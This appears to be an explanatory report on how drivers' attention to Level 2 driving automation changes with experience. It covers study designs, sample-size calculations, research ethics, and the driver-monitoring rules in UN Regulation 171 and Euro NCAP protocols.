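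Reaction times in simulators and real cars also agree to some extent. In a 160-minute road study, drivers responded to a test signal about equally fast overall with and without automation, but their responses slowed more over time with automation. In a simulator study of 48 people, responses with automation became slower after 40 minutes. Both results fit the vigilance decrement, but they are as hard to interpret as those of the Utah tests, because either too much or too little workload can slow responses.

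### Why agreement within one drive is not enough

For a single drive, the best-supported laboratory forecast is that automation makes people look away from the road more. There is also some support for forecasts that they slow down as the drive goes on and respond late to an unannounced hazard. Takeover times measured in a simulator may be useful for ranking conditions, but not for deciding how many seconds of warning a car should give. Measures of how hard drivers steer or accelerate transfer least well, since they depend on the feel of a real car and, in the existing experiments, on when the warning came. The amount of phone use or other activity in a simulator is also a poor predictor of the amount in a real car.

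Even a simulator with perfect absolute validity for a first drive would show only how people behave on a first drive. Several road experiments suggest that automation affects drivers differently once they have experience with it. In an hour-long road study by Naujoks and colleagues, the 32 drivers overall did no more unrelated activities with automation than without it, but those with previous Level 2 experience did more. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found that experienced users spent more time than others looking at an additional task while the automation was on. In a 2019 road study by Stapel and colleagues, only experienced users reported a lower workload with automation.

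As in the Virginia Tech comparison, the experienced drivers may have differed from the newcomers before they drove such a car. But if experience explains even part of the difference, results from a simulator that exactly reproduced newcomers' behavior on the road would still be wrong for owners.

Whether drivers' responses get faster or slower can also depend on the timescale. Responses slowed during a long drive with automation, but the commuters in Utah responded faster with automation after several weeks of use than before. Extrapolating from the slowdown within one drive would therefore have wrongly predicted slower responses after several weeks.

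## Study designs that could link short tests to long-term use

To link a short test to long-term use, researchers have to measure drivers when a system is new to them and again when they are used to it. Few studies do this. *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of Level 2 research by Britain's Department for Transport, covers 59 studies, many of which involved a single drive or only brief use.

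For the review, the National Centre for Social Research searched for studies with data from 2017 onwards and found 6,210 papers. Of these, 102 met its criteria, and it kept the 59 it judged most relevant and sound. Thirty of the 59 used real driving, 21 used simulators and eight were surveys. Five studies followed people through an extended period of everyday driving, and only one took place in the United Kingdom. These counts are a poor guide to how common each method is, because the reviewers deliberately favoured real driving over simulators.

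The review warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on existing Level 2 research when they consider newer driver control assistance systems (DCAS), especially those that start manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving DCAS, treats them as Level 2, so the driver's responsibility is the same as before. However, the driver's task changes from deciding when to change lanes to judging whether to stop a lane change that the car has begun.

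The warning applies more to some findings than to others. A phone draws attention from the road whether the driver or the car decides to change lanes, but researchers cannot use older cars to learn how quickly drivers stop checking manoeuvres that those cars never made on their own. Long studies also face a problem, because a carmaker may have replaced the system by the time researchers publish their results.

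### Silent failures early and late

The cheapest improvement on existing experiments would be to bring people back for repeated simulator drives and choose at random when the automation fails. Suppose 100 people each make ten half-hour drives. Half the people experience a silent failure on their first drive and the other half on their ninth. If the second group takes longer to react, repeated use is the likely cause, because people were assigned to the groups at random.

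Varying which drive the failure occurs on would fill the main gap in the five-drive simulator studies, where everyone experienced the failure on the last drive. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) did something similar within a single session by having the automation fail either early or late. Each person should experience only one failure, because people will probably monitor the automation differently after seeing it fail.

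Participants should also not know which drive is last. In one of the five-drive studies, glances away from the road appeared to get shorter again on the final drive, possibly because people expected something to happen. Researchers can avoid this by scheduling another drive after the failure.

The number of participants a study needs depends on how much repeated use affects drivers' reactions. If 60% of newcomers and 85% of practised users reacted late, researchers would need about 47 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 75% and 85%, they would need about 247 per group. Measuring reaction times in seconds, instead of sorting people into late and not late, would usually reduce these numbers.

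A rise in complacency over the ten half-hour drives would support the view that drivers learn it, while no change would suggest that newcomers' behaviour is a fair guide to later behaviour, at least over the first few hours. However, the drives total only five hours. The sceptics' main objections would also remain, because nobody is in danger and the experimenter decides when the automation is on.

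The AAA Foundation's Utah study covered a longer period by giving drivers the same controlled test before and after six to eight weeks of ordinary commuting. People can do better the second time simply because they have taken the test before. The Utah team tested both manual and automated driving each time, which deals with this problem if practice helps equally in both conditions. A stronger design would add a group who took both tests but commuted without automation in between. If response times fell by 40 milliseconds among the automation users and by 30 in the other group, only 10 milliseconds of the improvement could be due to experience with the automation.

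The Utah test measured how quickly drivers noticed a vibration, so it did not show how they would handle an error by the car. Researchers could add a silent failure on a closed track, with half of the drivers encountering it in the first test and half in the second. The study would also take a long time. If drivers share five cars equally and each has one for seven weeks, 30 people take 42 weeks and 100 people take 140 weeks, or nearly three years.

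Using people's own cars would remove that bottleneck. Researchers could invite new owners to a test track in their first week or after six months, again choosing the date at random. The owner would follow another car until it moved aside to reveal a dummy obstacle, as in the Swedish experiments. Those experiments tested people after half an hour with the automation, so their 28% crash rate could serve as a rough planning estimate for first-week owners. If the rate among six-month owners were 40%, researchers would need about 240 people in each group to detect the difference.

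The random date matters because people who dislike the automation may have stopped using it by month six. If researchers advertised for experienced users, they would attract those who had kept it on. With random dates, they can invite everyone assigned to month six and separately count those who have stopped using the automation.

This design comes closest to showing whether months on real roads make drivers slower to correct a real car. It cannot show how often owners would face such a situation, and a day at a test track differs from an ordinary journey. Production cars are also hard to use because their automation might brake for the dummy, so the researchers would need either the carmaker's help or a hazard that the system is known to miss.

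### The ethics of staging failures

Nobody could justify repeating the Swedish experiments in traffic with the same crash risk. A driver who fails on a test track hits a soft dummy, but the same lapse on a public road could injure people in other vehicles who never agreed to take part. The driver cannot give fully informed consent either, since a warning that the car will fail would spoil the test.

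A hidden safety driver with separate controls would reduce the danger but not remove it. The safety driver would also be supervising a car that seldom needs help, and would have only a few seconds to act after the participant failed to respond. Pipkorn and colleagues used a hidden driver on public roads but staged no hazard there.

Harmless probes suit public roads better. Researchers could place an unusual sign beside the route and later ask whether the driver had seen it, much as Jalal Eddine and colleagues tested people's memory of billboards in a simulator. A driver who missed the sign might still have noticed a stopped car, so the probe measures attention to the surroundings more than readiness to act. Safer probes are generally less like the silent failures that researchers want to understand.

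Researchers can face a similar problem even if they stage nothing. Suppose video from an owner's car shows the driver reading for half a minute at motorway speed. Telling the driver would change the behaviour under study, but staying silent would leave other people at risk. The team should therefore set a rule in advance, such as checking recordings weekly and contacting anyone who crosses a stated limit, and explain it when people enrol.

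Researchers should report how many drivers they contacted or removed. Omitting the most dangerous drivers without saying so would make experienced owners look more attentive than they were. After tests that involve deception, researchers must also explain the test fully to participants, out of respect for them and because someone who has just hit a dummy may lose all confidence in a useful system.

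### Owner panels, software updates and fleet data

Following the same owners over a long period would give the clearest picture of when attention changes. Researchers would recruit buyers before delivery, fit cameras in their cars, and ask them to drive without automation for the first month. The owners would then use the automation as they liked for a year or more, except on randomly chosen manual days like those in the Utah study. Comparing their driving on manual days with their driving on other days would show whether they were becoming more distracted only with the automation or in all their driving.

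The Dutch trial and MIT's recordings of Tesla owners each cover part of this design. The Department for Transport review also calls for long-term naturalistic studies in varied driving conditions. Following the same drivers over the long term could show whether the changes seen in the first month continue, level off or reverse.

Buyers who agree to do without a feature they have paid for may be unusually patient or interested in road safety. Cameras may also make people behave better, particularly at first. Researchers should spread start dates over the year, because if everyone began in July, their sixth month would fall in winter and the researchers could mistake the effects of darkness and rain for those of experience. Because silent failures are rare, researchers would have to rely mostly on glances and other activities, even with a large panel.

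Researchers could use software updates to test the attention account, in which people monitor a car less as it improves. If a carmaker released an update to randomly selected owners first, researchers could compare them with owners still waiting for it. Suppose both groups looked away from the road 16% of the time before the release, and afterwards those with the update did so 20% of the time and those without it 18%. The estimated effect of the update would be two percentage points, because looking away rose by four points with the update and by two points without it.

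The Volvo trial could not isolate the effect of its software updates, but the release of a new Mercedes system in Germany has some of the features a study would need to do so. According to *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval* (2026), selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich get early access from December 2026, and the rest of the country follows in the first half of 2027. Owners of suitable cars can add the system through an over-the-air update.

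Drivers in Munich and Hamburg differ in more than their software, and customers selected for early access may be more enthusiastic than others. Mercedes could make the comparison much fairer by choosing early users at random from those who apply. It would also have to record attention in the same way before and after the update. If the new software also changed the rules for warnings, more warnings could mean that drivers were paying less attention or only that the rules were stricter.

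A staggered release provides a comparison group only during the months when some owners are still waiting for the update. After that, changes over the following year are again hard to separate from the effects of seasons, traffic and further updates.

Some cars already on the road have cameras that check where the driver is looking. With data from a carmaker's whole fleet, researchers could compare each owner's first 1,000 miles with later ones and gather the millions of miles needed to study rare failures. The data would also include people who would never volunteer for a camera study, although privacy rules and owners' choices would still leave some out.

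Counts of warnings would have the same weaknesses as in the Tesla study, so researchers would need data on the length of each glance, the software version and whether the automation was on. According to the Department for Transport review, users may be comfortable sharing physiological data to improve safety but not if it could raise their insurance premiums, so researchers' access would depend partly on who else could see the records.

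Fleet averages can also mislead. Suppose new owners trigger one warning to look at the road per 100 miles and long-term owners trigger two. If each group drives half of the miles, the fleet average is 1.5. If sales then grow until new owners drive three quarters of the miles, the average falls to 1.25. The carmaker could report a 17% improvement even though no driver had become more attentive. To detect learning, researchers have to follow individual drivers, or at least group them by how long they have used the system.

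### Following the same drivers from the laboratory to their own cars

All of these designs can show how an average changes. To find out whether a laboratory session identifies the people who will later monitor poorly, researchers must test individuals and then follow the same people on the road. No published study appears to have done this.

A study could begin with an hour in a simulator, part of it manual and part automated, while an eye tracker records the share of time each driver spends in glances away from the road that last more than two seconds. Cameras in the drivers' own cars would record the same measure over the next six months. The researchers would then calculate how closely the drivers' rankings in the laboratory matched their rankings on the road.

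Measurement error will make the match look weaker than it is. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them. The remainder is noise, such as one driver's bad night or another's unusually quiet week. Suppose the true correlation between laboratory and everyday monitoring is 0.5, the laboratory score has a reliability of 0.6 and the field score has a reliability of 0.5. These values are assumptions for planning, and a pilot study should check them. The correlation researchers can expect to observe is:

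r = 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.274, or about 0.27

To find the sample size, they first convert the correlation with a formula known as Fisher's transformation, which makes its random variation easier to handle:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + 0.274) / (1 − 0.274)] = 0.281

In a sample of n drivers, the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3). For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive, the sample size is therefore:

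n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / 0.281]² + 3 = 102.3, rounded up to 103

With perfect measurements, 29 drivers would have been enough. The table shows how many would be needed under other plausible assumptions, with a true correlation of 0.5 in every row.

| Situation | Expected observed correlation | Drivers with usable data |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 0.50 | 29 |
| Two laboratory sessions, raising reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.31 | 82 |
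| Original assumptions | 0.27 | 103 |
| Software changes lower field reliability from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.24 | 129 |
| Dropout narrows the spread of laboratory scores by a fifth | 0.22 | 157 |
| Both scores are differences between automated and manual driving, with reliability 0.4 | 0.20 | 194 |

With the second laboratory session, the study needs 21 fewer drivers. Each of them would have needed a camera for six months, so the session is probably worth the money.

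The last row deals with the problem that some people look at their phones a lot with or without automation. They would score badly both in the laboratory and on the road, so the two scores would correlate even if automation had no effect on anyone. To study complacency, researchers should subtract each person's manual score from their automated score, or adjust for the manual score statistically.

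Subtracting one score from the other gives a less reliable measure, because it removes much of what is stable about a person but keeps the noise from both scores. If the manual and automated scores each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A study with 103 people could therefore be large enough to show that distractible people remain distractible but too small to show that laboratory scores predict complacency.

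Even if the study of 103 people found a correlation of 0.27, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.08 to 0.44. Correcting for unreliable measurement would give an interval of about 0.15 to 0.81 for the true correlation. The researchers could conclude that some link exists, but the laboratory test might still be nearly useless or very good. They would need about 330 drivers to narrow the interval to about 0.1 on each side of the observed correlation.

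The 103 drivers are those who remain at the end of the study. If a quarter drop out, the researchers must recruit 138. If a fifth drop out and 15% of the rest hardly use the automation, they must recruit about 152. These calculations assume that the drivers who leave resemble those who stay. If the most nervous and the most careless leave, the remaining scores are more alike, and the correlation falls as in the fifth row of the table. The researchers should compare the laboratory scores of those who left with those of the rest, and ask why people left.

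If a driver stops using the automation, the analysis should treat that as a result. A cautious driver who stops using it in the second week will never become complacent with it, and a laboratory score that predicted this would be useful. The analysis should include hours of use as well as monitoring per hour. Drivers should get a monitoring score only after a minimum amount of assisted driving, such as ten hours. The few minutes per driver in one of the Volvo groups would be far too little.

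The cars' software will probably change during the six months. If everyone drives the same model and receives an update on the same day, researchers can still compare drivers' ranks before and after the update with their laboratory ranks. If updates arrive at different times, some drivers will look worse only because they had a different version for longer. Researchers can adjust for this if they record the software version for each trip. They should not ask owners to refuse updates, since some updates correct safety faults.

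The laboratory session can also change the behavior it is meant to predict. Someone who crashes in a simulator because the automation failed silently may monitor the automation in their own car more carefully for months. Researchers could stage the failure after the six months rather than in the first session, or include it in the first session for a random half of the drivers and check whether they behave differently on the road.

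A study of this kind should report the first and sixth months separately. If laboratory scores predicted the first month well but the sixth badly, this would support the view that later experience shapes complacency. A similar correlation in both months would suggest that drivers keep their relative positions even if they all become less attentive. Comparing two correlations requires more drivers than detecting one, so 103 drivers would probably be too few to tell these outcomes apart.

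### What approval rules and safety ratings require

In the introduction to the UN regulation, UNECE states almost the full learning view, that the better a system is, the more likely a driver is to trust it and to supervise it less over time. But the regulation's sections on driver monitoring, validation and reporting do not require repeated tests of the same drivers. Validation consists of an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of the system after sale.

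The original version of the regulation, in force since September 2024, requires the car to check both the driver's hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, it must prompt the driver to look at the road after at most five seconds of looking away. If the driver keeps looking away, the car must intensify the prompt within another three seconds and tell the driver to take control within five more. It must begin to stop itself no later than ten seconds after the first intensified prompt. A driver who never looked up could travel for up to 18 seconds, or about 480 metres at 60 mph, before the car began to stop.

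Under the regulation, a glance back at the road of 0.2 seconds can be enough to count as renewed attention, as it was in the San Antonio car. The UN rules also require manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road, but manufacturers can choose the method. According to the introduction, current systems cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

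At a minimum, manufacturers must lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip if the car has had to start stopping itself more than once. The Tesla drivers who learned to respond to early warnings would seldom have reached that point. Such a rule deters people from ignoring the car's warnings altogether but does little to stop them from looking away between warnings.

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, and carmakers want high ratings even though it is not a regulator. Its 2025 protocol sets a limit of ten seconds of looking away within any 30-second period, after which the driver must look back for two seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit, but had already received two alerts, and a third might not have saved anyone. In the five-drive simulator studies, the car applied both the UN and the Euro NCAP limits,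 and most drivers still reacted late to the silent failure.

Euro NCAP (2023) rated driver monitoring using a dossier from the manufacturer and spot tests by its own laboratories. Spot tests can show whether a camera detects someone looking at a phone, but not whether owners will have found ways around the camera after six months.

In June 2026, the countries that apply the UN regulation adopted a further version, the 02 series, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the proposal for this version, which covers manoeuvres that the car starts by itself away from motorways and periods when it does not ask for hands on the wheel. The proposal also strengthens the rules on monitoring and warning drivers. According to the report on the Mercedes system,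 the new framework is expected to take effect in January 2027.

Some governments have asked for the kind of evidence that long-term studies could provide. When a UN working party discussed the 02 series in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys before amending them. Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway's representative also worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring these systems too close to automated driving.

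Decisions on individual systems continue in the meantime. EU member states may vote on Tesla's supervised driving system on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

Once a system is on sale, the original UN rules require its manufacturer to report to the approval authority any crash it learns of that caused an injury needing medical care or set off an airbag, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system contributed. In 2025, the countries applying the regulation adopted guidance on how their authorities should share information about such incidents through a common database (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2025).

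Manufacturers must also report, at least once a year, the number of equipped cars, the distance driven with the system, known serious crashes, how often cars stopped themselves because the driver did not respond, and how often the system switched itself off. If the system has changed significantly, they must give separate figures for each version, which would help anyone studying the effect of an update. They do not have to report warnings to look at the road or the length of glances, or separate new users from experienced ones.

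In the United States, NHTSA has used Standing General Order 2021-01 to collect reports of incidents involving Level 2 systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists the amended order among documents presented to UN negotiators in 2022. Incident reports can reveal a dangerous pattern quickly, but they omit trips on which drivers looked away and nothing happened. Without data on those trips, researchers cannot tell whether the risk per mile rises with experience.

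A small addition to the yearly UN report would make it far more useful for this question. Manufacturers could state how many times per 1,000 km their systems warn drivers to look at the road, with separate figures for drivers in their first month of use, their second to sixth months, and later. The figures would still have all the weaknesses of warnings as a measure, but they would cover whole fleets, and researchers could use a sharp rise after the first month to choose which systems to study more closely.
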